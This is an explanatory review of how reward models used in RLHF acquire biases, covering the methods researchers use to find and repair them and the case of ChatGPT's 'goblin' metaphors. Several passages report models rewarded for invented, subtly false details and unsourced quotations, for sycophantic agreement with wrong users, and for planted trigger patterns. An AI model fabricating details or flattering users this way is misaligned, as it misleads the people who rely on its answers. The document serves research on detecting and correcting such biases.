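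An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, so training that raises the score of one response tends to raise the scores of responses with similar representations, which often have similar meanings. An implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Finding that "love" scores highest under an implicit reward would therefore be weaker evidence of how it scores "affection", or a paragraph in praise of friendship, than the same result from an explicit reward model.

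A high implicit reward also doesn't mean that the model will give the response. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to distinguish correct from incorrect routes in a puzzle where the route must visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of test pairs correctly, yet the model never produced a correct route. The implicit reward depends on how much more likely a response has become, and a response that started at one in a trillion can become a thousand times more likely and still almost never appear.

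## Describing in words what a reward model favours

An extreme response shows what a reward model scores highly, but not why. For example, GRM-Gemma2-2B gives a very high score to "LIFE" with two asterisks in front of it, and the cause could be the word, the capitals, the asterisks or a combination. Several methods, most of them from 2026, instead produce a description of what the model favours, such as "prefers bold text". A description covers many responses at once, but it can be false even when all the scores it is based on are correct.

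### Counterfactual pairs

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, begin with a definition. An attribute is a property that a response either has or lacks, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". To test whether a reward model prefers an attribute, they compare two versions of a response, one with the attribute and one without it, that differ as little as possible in other ways. This is a counterfactual pair. Over many pairs, they compute two numbers:

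R(A) = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge model prefers the version with the attribute

Ties count as half. The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model prefers responses with the attribute but the judge prefers responses without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is used as the judge instead of people because they would cost too much.

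An attribute's effect on the score is hard to isolate by comparing ordinary responses that have it with ones that don't. Responses with bold text, for example, also tend to be longer and better organised, and some attributes almost never occur in ordinary text.

Another language model makes the pairs by rewriting existing responses, with instructions to add the attribute and change nothing else. The final tests used rewriters from three companies so that the result wouldn't depend on one rewriter's quirks. A language model that graded the pairs gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the attribute.

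In most pairs, only the response with the attribute was rewritten, which is a weakness. Most of the original responses lacked the attribute, so the researchers saved money by using them unchanged as the version without it. Any other improvement the rewriter made would then be credited to the attribute. However, the judge compares the same two responses, and the attribute counts as a bias only if the judge still prefers the original.

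Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time and comes from the developer of three of the ten models in the token study. They first tested seven formatting features. On 512 varied prompts, the model preferred only one of them, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. Emoji did not raise its scores on the varied prompts, although they were common in the high-scoring replies that gradient searches found for GRM-Gemma2-2B.

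### From a typo to triple spaces

The researchers could use the definition to test an attribute but not to find one, so they also built a search. They listed 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had a language model write prompts for each. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

A language model then read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposed attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers didn't tell it they were looking for biases, because it might have listed those it knew from published research. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst, and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common. This encouraged the language model to describe those answers in terms of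 faults.

This produced 64 starting attributes per topic, which went through five rounds of an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, the program measured R(A) on 16 or 32 prompts and dropped the attributes with the lowest values. It then measured J(A) for the rest and dropped those with the highest. Of the remaining attributes, it kept those with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A). At the start of the next round, a language model wrote four variations of each attribute kept.

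For questions about politics, one line of descent went as follows:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias, but they were probably kept because the judge rated them so poorly. A variation on doubled words then led to extra spaces, which raised the reward model's score. Tripling the spaces reduced the gain in score but made the judge's verdicts almost unanimously negative. Small differences between the rows mean little, because each round used a new sample of prompts.

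If the search had tested only the first ideas proposed, it would have found nothing beyond typos. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of search with three rounds and with a single large batch, testing 320 attributes in each case. More rounds gave better results, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics yielded any biases.

A gain of 0.41 points means the reward model predicts that people would choose the triple-spaced text 60 percent of the time. The preference appeared for most, but not all, conversational prompts that called for plain text. RLHF is unlikely to teach a policy to use triple spaces, since none of the sampled answers had them.

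Benchmarks had not revealed this. The hardest part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the better response when the worse one has more attractive formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B scores 86.5 percent on this part, compared with 42.1 percent for an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. Evidently, a reward model can do well against familiar formatting tricks and still be misled by one that no benchmark includes.

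Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the RewardBench 2 data for them without using any reward model. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal was almost always the preferred response, so a reward model could get some of these questions right just by favouring apologies.

### Invented details

A more worrying bias appeared on questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation. One user asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly let players on different systems play together. The original answer was that the model couldn't verify this. The rewritten answer added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes."

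Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and wrote their own attribute, which called for specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6 percent of the time. A gap that size corresponds to a predicted 93 percent chance that the answer with the details is preferred. With a β of 1, RLHF would multiply the odds of that answer by about 12.

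Language models invent details readily, so a policy could learn this far more easily than it could learn to use triple spaces. About 15 percent of the ordinary answers on the same topic already included a claim of having run a search and a report of its findings. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this help explain an earlier finding that RLHF made language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

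Some of the 2.52-point gain may come from the rewritten responses saying more, rather than from the added details being false. Several of the printed originals are one-sentence refusals. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer, but a single sentence has little room for details. Adding true details of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the details being false.

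The case also shows that a description can be correct but too narrow. The preference for unsourced quotations was one form of a wider preference, which only a person noticed.

Seventeen candidate descriptions from seven of the 20 topics reached a final test on new prompts. To pass, a candidate had to show a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten passed, and the seven that failed had already passed a significance test on separate prompts. One favourable test is therefore not enough to trust a description, although the final test was stricter.

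The candidates also show how much the search depends on its judge. Some are clear faults, such as a chatbot's claim that it continuously learns from its conversations. Another is suggesting a mental health professional to someone who might be distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider kind. If the judge shares a reward model's bias, the search will discard that bias.

To see what the search might miss, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure". The first step often proposed the right attribute even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute. The researchers made only ten attempts per setting and didn't test the later rounds this way.

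### A rubric that imitates a reward model

A list of biases leaves out whatever a reward model does well. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, tried to describe all of a reward model's preferences at once. They work at OpenAI and studied reward models trained there, whereas most published work in this area uses open models. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), looks for a rubric that makes a judge model choose as the reward model does. It minimises

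average over pairs of KL(reward model's preference, judge's preference given the rubric),

where each preference is the probability that one response beats the other. If the reward model gives response A a 73 percent chance of winning and the judge agrees exactly, the divergence is zero. It is 0.11 if the judge is undecided and 0.46 if the judge gives A only 27 percent.

A language model learns to write such rubrics by reinforcement learning. At each step, it writes a batch of rubrics. The judge, which doesn't change during training, applies each one to a set of response pairs. The rubric's reward is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. The training algorithm then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that earned high rewards, and the program rewrites the instructions for the next batch based on what worked.

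Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One was trained on data from population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on data from population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. One of the best rubrics for population A ranks relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names second ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy fourth. It also favours accepting the user's premise and penalises refusing to guess. The rubric for population B ranks giving exactly what the user asked for first and factual accuracy second, and it penalises invented specifics.

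The finding about population A resembles Skywork-V2-8B's preference for invented details. Both are plausible because people who can't check an answer may well prefer the more concrete one. The evidence about population A is weaker, though, because the order of the criteria in a rubric only suggests what the reward model would do if accuracy and concreteness conflicted, whereas Wang and colleagues added invented details to responses and measured the scores. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast between the rubrics may not come only from what the people valued.

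For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached an accuracy of about 76 percent on new pairs, compared with about 64 percent for rubrics trained on people's original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model gives a clearer signal because it averages out the noise in individual choices. That makes the rubric a better description of the reward model, but not necessarily of the people. Even at 76 percent, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. They would also agree on many pairs without a rubric, since both can recognise a good answer. Some criteria may therefore contribute nothing, and removing them one at a time would show which.

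The rubrics became simpler during training. Early ones for population B had elaborate rules that capped the total score for certain faults. Later ones dropped most of these rules, left more to the judge and matched the reward model better. But they explain less about what the reward model favours, because the scores depend more on the judge's unwritten standards.

In another test, the reward model was trained on people's ratings of how web pages looked. The resulting rubric put content, layout and typography above usability, and the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons to a plainer one with the same content. The rubric fits what the raters were asked to judge, and the problem would come from using the score as a measure of overall quality.

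### Features inside the network

The methods described so far need only a reward model's scores. With access to its weights, researchers can also study the intermediate numbers it computes. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of features, from which it can reconstruct the original numbers. For any given text, nearly all the features are zero. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

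In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the features that changed its score most. Some of the preferences they found were clearly spurious. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, and including a web address lowered the score of other answers. Switching off the relevant features removed only part of these effects. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but had less success finding undesirable preferences with them than with the search they later settled on.

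Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded the layers above it and trained a reward model in which the score is a weighted sum of the features:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

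Here z is how strongly a feature responds to the text, and w is its learned weight. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, M is 65,536, but at most 192 features can be active at once. Every score therefore breaks down exactly into at most 192 contributions.

The names of the features are less exact. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and the texts printed for it, about theft and destroying evidence, fit the name. A feature named for ethical considerations has a positive weight, but one of its texts is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which has no ethical content. If such lines often activate the feature, the reward model may be rewarding polite endings that GPT-4o mislabelled as ethics.

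Zhang and colleagues show that the features affect the score. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged. The design also didn't reduce accuracy. Their model, which keeps 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an older Skywork model at 71.8, although they left Skywork-V2-8B out of the comparison. When they replaced the sparse autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer, the score fell to 68.4.

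### Training an explainer on its mistakes

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the newest approach, trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices and uses counterfactual pairs to correct it. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference.

Each proposal must pass a test in both directions. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. This guards against the weakness in one-sided pairs, because if rewriting raised the score of every response regardless of the behaviour, the second score would rise too and the proposal would fail.

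The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then produces several sets of proposals for each pair, and direct preference optimization trains it to favour those that passed both tests over those that didn't. The table shows, for three reward models, how often proposals passed both tests on 300 new pairs.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
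|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| 4-billion-parameter explainer, before feedback | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| The same explainer, after feedback | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model helped in every case, and a small explainer eventually outperformed its much larger teacher model. But more than half of the small explainer's explanations still failed. A quarter would pass both tests if edits moved scores up or down at random, so some of the explanations that passed did so by chance.

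The explanations would have looked far better if they had been tested only on whether they predicted which response the reward model preferred. For FsfairX, 92 percent of the trained explainer's descriptions did so correctly, almost twice the share that passed both tests. Prediction alone is a weaker test because a description can identify the preferred response by a feature that had no effect on its score.

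He and colleagues then combined explanations from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into six suspected biases, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's own details and adding precise ranges of uncertainty. Whether these are faults depends on the answer. A range is useful if it comes from data, but in their example the rewriter made one up.

### Comparison with token search

| Method | Access | Main cost | Coverage | Main risk of a false story |
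|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | Scores and the vocabulary | 128,000 to 256,000 short passes per prompt | Every one-token reply to that prompt | A person misreads the list |
| Evolutionary search | Scores | About 11,000 rewrites per topic, plus the judge | Whole responses, but only attributes that a language model proposes | The rewrite changes something else, or the judge is wrong |
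| ARGO | Scores | Up to 1,000 training steps, with many judge verdicts in each | Broad preferences across a dataset | The rubric contains criteria that have no effect |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Training on about a billion tokens | Whatever the features capture | The name doesn't fit the feature |
| RewardExplainer | Scores | Rewrites and training, then one short answer per pair | Any pair of responses | The explanation is plausible but not the cause |

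The figure for evolutionary search is an estimate based on the published settings, assuming one response per prompt. A rewrite takes much more computation than a pass for a one-token reply, because a language model has to write a whole response.

Token search is the only method in the table that can rule something out. The reward model may favour flattery even if none of the other methods detects it.

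On the other hand, no list of tokens could have revealed the preference for invented details, because whether a detail is invented depends on the question and the facts. Token search can also find preferences that nobody would call a fault. Evolutionary search keeps only attributes that the judge dislikes, so it would discard a tendency to rank "love" above "freedom", however strong. The methods therefore reveal different things, and researchers could use them to check each other. They could use a rubric or an explainer to propose why a word ranks first, then test that explanation in ordinary answers with counterfactual pairs.

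### Which biases an edit can remove

If a description is right, it should be possible to use it to repair the reward model. Fein and colleagues tested how far a very simple repair goes. They take responses with and without some property, such as hedging, and average the network's final representations of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from the representation h of every new response:

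new h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes everything along p. This has the same effect as removing p from the final layer's weights, which *HARVE* edits.

The edit reduced three biases. The test for length bias used school mathematics, comparing wrong answers with short correct answers and with correct answers almost three times as long. An old reward model favoured the long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a wrong answer, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. The edit reduced the gap in both cases because it removes the influence of length in either direction. It also reduced the penalty for hedging and, in three of the five models, a preference for answers in certain positions in a list. With all three edits applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

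Even these edits can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the statement of confidence a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether it had picked the right answer. The full edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B, where confidence had already been fairly informative.

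The edit couldn't reduce sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time, with Skywork-V2-8B at 31 percent. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a single direction seems to represent both sycophancy and useful agreement. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to the edit.

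An edit can also target individual neurons inside the network. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity tracked one of five features: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt. They fixed each of these neurons at its median value. The neurons made up less than 2 percent of the total, and most were in the early layers. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 68.0 to 68.6 percent for GRM-Gemma2-2B, the model that favours asterisks, and hardly changed for FsfairX, the other reward model tested.

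Their comparisons also show that correcting a bias can go too far. A method that corrects scores for length raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench from 50 to 80 percent. On the easy part, where the better response also has the better formatting, accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent. The correction had replaced one bias with its opposite, but a benchmark with only hard pairs would have shown only the improvement.

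Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, address this by choosing edits for each new dataset and limiting their strength. They use a sparse autoencoder, but assign some of its features in advance to attributes such as length, confidence, sycophancy and emoji, and train those features on responses with known differences. For each attribute, they then find a direction C along which the network's representations vary with that feature, and edit the weights w of the final layer:

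new w = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

They choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much accuracy on ordinary pairs may fall. For a new dataset, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires responses and their scores, but no human preferences.

| Benchmark | Original | After further training | After BiasReducer |
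|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These are averages over five reward models, and the gains from BiasReducer are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Even after the largest gain, accuracy is only about chance on pairs chosen because style conflicts with what people preferred. The first two benchmarks consist of such pairs, so the limit on lost accuracy is the main protection against overcorrection.

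A sparse autoencoder's feature can match an attribute well without showing how the score depends on it, so reading these features as explanations can mislead. When Liu and colleagues edited along the direction the autoencoder uses to represent an attribute, the single-edit version of their method gained less than one point on every benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points when they edited along the direction C.

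He et al. instead repaired reward models by retraining them. They added the suspected biases to the worse response in existing preference pairs, so that the reward model would learn to ignore them. On JudgeBiasBench, this targeted data raised FsfairX from 62.6 to 70.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 65.1 percent. The newer Skywork model scored 76.6 percent with the targeted data and 76.4 percent with the ordinary data, so the descriptions added almost nothing.

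Liu and colleagues also trained policies against RM-Mistral-7B before and after editing it. The average answer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers of the policy trained with the edited model as better and about half as sycophantic. A Llama policy trained with the edited model was also less wordy and less sycophantic, with no change in quality. These results don't necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that sycophancy resists linear edits. Fein and colleagues counted how often a reward model sided with a user's wrong answer, while Liu and colleagues had a judge look for sycophancy in a policy's ordinary replies. An edit could make those replies less flattering and still leave the reward model inclined to agree with a user who is wrong.

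## A rewarded word in a deployed model

A word that a reward favors can show up in a chatbot's responses to users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why ChatGPT had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare.

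Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained part of this. But goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

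That figure counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the effect. A dataset in which the words gained a hundredth of a point counts as much as one in which they gained two points. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would put 16 or more of the 21 in favour about 1 percent of the time.

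The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the text around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Scoring one answer twice, once as written and once with "goblin" replaced by "bug", would be better evidence.

### How the word spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training made mentions of the creatures more common in answers with the prompt, mentions in answers without it rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 per hundred answers with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 3 to 9 per ten thousand without it.

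A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this because it treats each prompt separately. Under the formula, a reward that applies to one kind of prompt leaves the best policy for all other prompts unchanged.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes the word more common in the model's training outputs. Some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates them picks up the word without any reward for it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also suspiciously common, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

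GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the feedback loop, although the habit could also have spread directly through the shared weights.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it needed a cruder fix. When employees tried the model in Codex and saw it mention creatures again, the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of a list of creatures, and animals in general, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and the public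 could read it on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it.

### What the case proves

The account makes a good case that a reward for a style can spread a particular word through a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The reward signal gave higher scores to outputs with the word, the word became more common during training, and users saw the result. The account doesn't include a controlled comparison, in which OpenAI would train the same model with and without the reward signal.

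The drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 after March is weak evidence about the reward. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed a prompt but did not change the model's weights. Two-thirds of the mentions had come from that personality, so retiring it would have cut them sharply whatever their cause.

OpenAI doesn't say what kind of reward signal it was. It may have been a reward model trained on people's choices, or a judge model told to grade how well an answer fits the personality. If it was a judge model, no person may ever have preferred an answer because it had a goblin in it. The example is therefore better evidence about rewards in general than about human feedback.

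OpenAI also worked backwards, from the model's behaviour to the reward. Nobody had found the preference by testing the reward beforehand.

### Could a test have caught it earlier?

An exhaustive token search might have missed the preference for "goblin". The reward favored the word inside longer answers, and the score of "goblin" as a complete reply to a question about the greatest thing ever is weak evidence of how it would score in a metaphor for a software fault. A prompt such as "In one word, what is hiding in my code?" would be a closer test of that use. Even then, "goblin" might have been one of many playful words near the top, and a reader of the list could reasonably have concluded that the reward was working as intended. The search would also skip the word if the vocabulary splits it into several tokens.

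A description in words could have the same problem. ARGO, OpenAI's method for writing rubrics that match a reward model's preferences, might have produced a rubric that favored playful metaphors without mentioning goblins.

The with-and-without comparison looks more promising because developers could run it on every word during training, using outputs and scores they already have. For each word, a program would take the average score of the outputs that contain it and subtract the average score of outputs on the same task that don't. It would then rank the words by the difference. This would also be a vocabulary search, but it would test each word in outputs where the model used it.

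Such a ranking would need a second step. Among 50,000 words, a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about 50 by chance. Other words would rank high because they belong to correct answers. The second step would be to swap each suspicious word for a neutral one in the same answer and rescore it, which would remove most of these.

Deciding when to test is harder, because the model may write "goblin" too rarely before training for any comparison. The automated search by Wang and colleagues also did worse with attributes that almost none of the sampled answers had. The word becomes easier to detect as it spreads, so repeating the check throughout training would probably have worked better than testing once at the start.

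### Overused words and human feedback

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Chatbots had well-known tics long before the goblins, and outside researchers have tried to trace their origins without access to the companies' rewards.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", that had spiked in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did. They found no sign that the words were unusually common in the kinds of text models learn from. Tests on Meta's Llama 2 were consistent with human feedback contributing to the overuse, but an experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

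Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a better design. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one only pretrained and one also tuned on instructions and human preferences, and compared the continuations. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained version. "Nuanced" showed the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, but the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences in a corpus of this size.

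They then tested whether people prefer such words. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words. The raters were 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often recruit annotators. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained.

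Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time. This is significant in a simple test (p < 0.01), but that test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same average, 0.524, and a z-score of 33, but that z-score compares the average with zero. The same figures give a z-score of about 1.5, which is not significant, when the average is compared with 0.5, the value for no preference.

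Even if the preference is real, it's too small to explain the overuse by itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4 percent corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the preferred version by 1.1, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. For the same lead to produce that increase, β would have to be about 35. The preference was also for many words together, so the lead for any one of them is probably smaller. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6 percent of the time.

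Supervised fine-tuning is another possible source. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick a word, and "serendipity" made up 46 percent of the answers. One open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has public checkpoints from each stage of training:

| Stage of training | Share of "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% |
| Direct preference optimization | 7% |
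| Reinforcement learning | 2% |

Preference training made this model use its favourite word less often. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so a model can form such a habit without seeing many examples that contain the word. Parikh also found that across 96 such requests, fine-tuning did more than any other training stage to move models towards the answers that most models give, though the pretrained models often ranked those answers first already.

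Preferences and training can also push in the same direction. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. In just over half of 307 cases it was correct but unnecessary, either because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already made the correction.

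To test reward models, the researchers reversed the order to "Y, not X" without changing the content. Where the construction was unnecessary, three of the five reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth, ArmoRM, had a weaker preference for the original order, and the fifth preferred the reversed order.

The construction also became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five families of open models, and again after direct preference optimization in the two families with checkpoints from that stage. In the preference data for those two, the chosen answers contained it 15 and 27 percent more often than the rejected ones. But ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it at no more than about half the human rate. These training steps therefore don't account for the overuse in the commercial models, and there is no evidence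 that the reward models in the study were used to train any of them.

### From a reward's preferences to a policy's habits

No published study appears to have ranked a reward model's vocabulary, trained a policy against that reward model and checked whether the top words became more common. Christian and colleagues did only the first step. *Patterning in Practice* calls it plausible that reward models' biases contribute to chatbots' tics, but doesn't test the idea. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other habits.

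Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a habit should grow. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the habit, and the KL penalty is strong, then

change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average score with the habit − average score without it).

With a β of 0.2, a word that appears in one answer out of a thousand and has a lead of 0.5 points would become about 10 percent more common. A word that the model never writes wouldn't spread, however high its score, as in the earlier worked example on the KL penalty.

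When the penalty is weaker, average scores are no longer enough to predict whether a habit will spread. The exact result compares the averages of e^(β × score), which depend heavily on the highest scores. A few answers with very high scores can therefore make a habit spread even if answers with the habit usually score lower. This is a theoretical reason to examine a reward model's highest-scoring responses, provided the policy can produce them. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that the gap in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

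A policy may learn only a weak form of a preference in its reward. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) altered 1 percent of the training examples so that the reward favoured an odd stylistic pattern, such as a run of emoji, whenever a document contained a certain marker. On two tasks, the marker raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48 and 0.53 points. After reinforcement learning, it raised the log probability of the pattern by only 0.08 and 0.12, which made the pattern 8 and 13 percent more likely.

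Chen and colleagues conclude that 17 to 23 percent of the preference carried over from the reward model to the policy. But they calculate this percentage by dividing a change in log probability by a difference in score, and by the optimal-policy formula the result should be close to β for a rare pattern. A low percentage could therefore mean that the penalty was strong, rather than that training lost most of the signal. The effect also varied between runs. At a threshold that 10 percent of unaffected policies exceeded, the test detected 67 percent of the affected policies on one task and 60 percent on the other. All the models had about 2 billion parameters or fewer.

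In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report that their reward model favoured a planted keyword in 76.9 percent of matched pairs. The share of a policy's answers containing the keyword rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent, though in that setup the keyword also tended to come with better answers.

A more direct test is to change the reward while keeping the policy and training method the same. Liu and colleagues did this with their edited reward model, and the policies trained with it were less wordy than those trained with the original. The judge's rating of unnecessary wordiness in the Qwen policy rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with the original, but only to 0.58 with the edited one. This is good evidence that a reward model's biases can shape a policy's style. Training can act on wordiness from the first step, though, because every answer has a length. It can reward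 a rare word only once the policy happens to write it.
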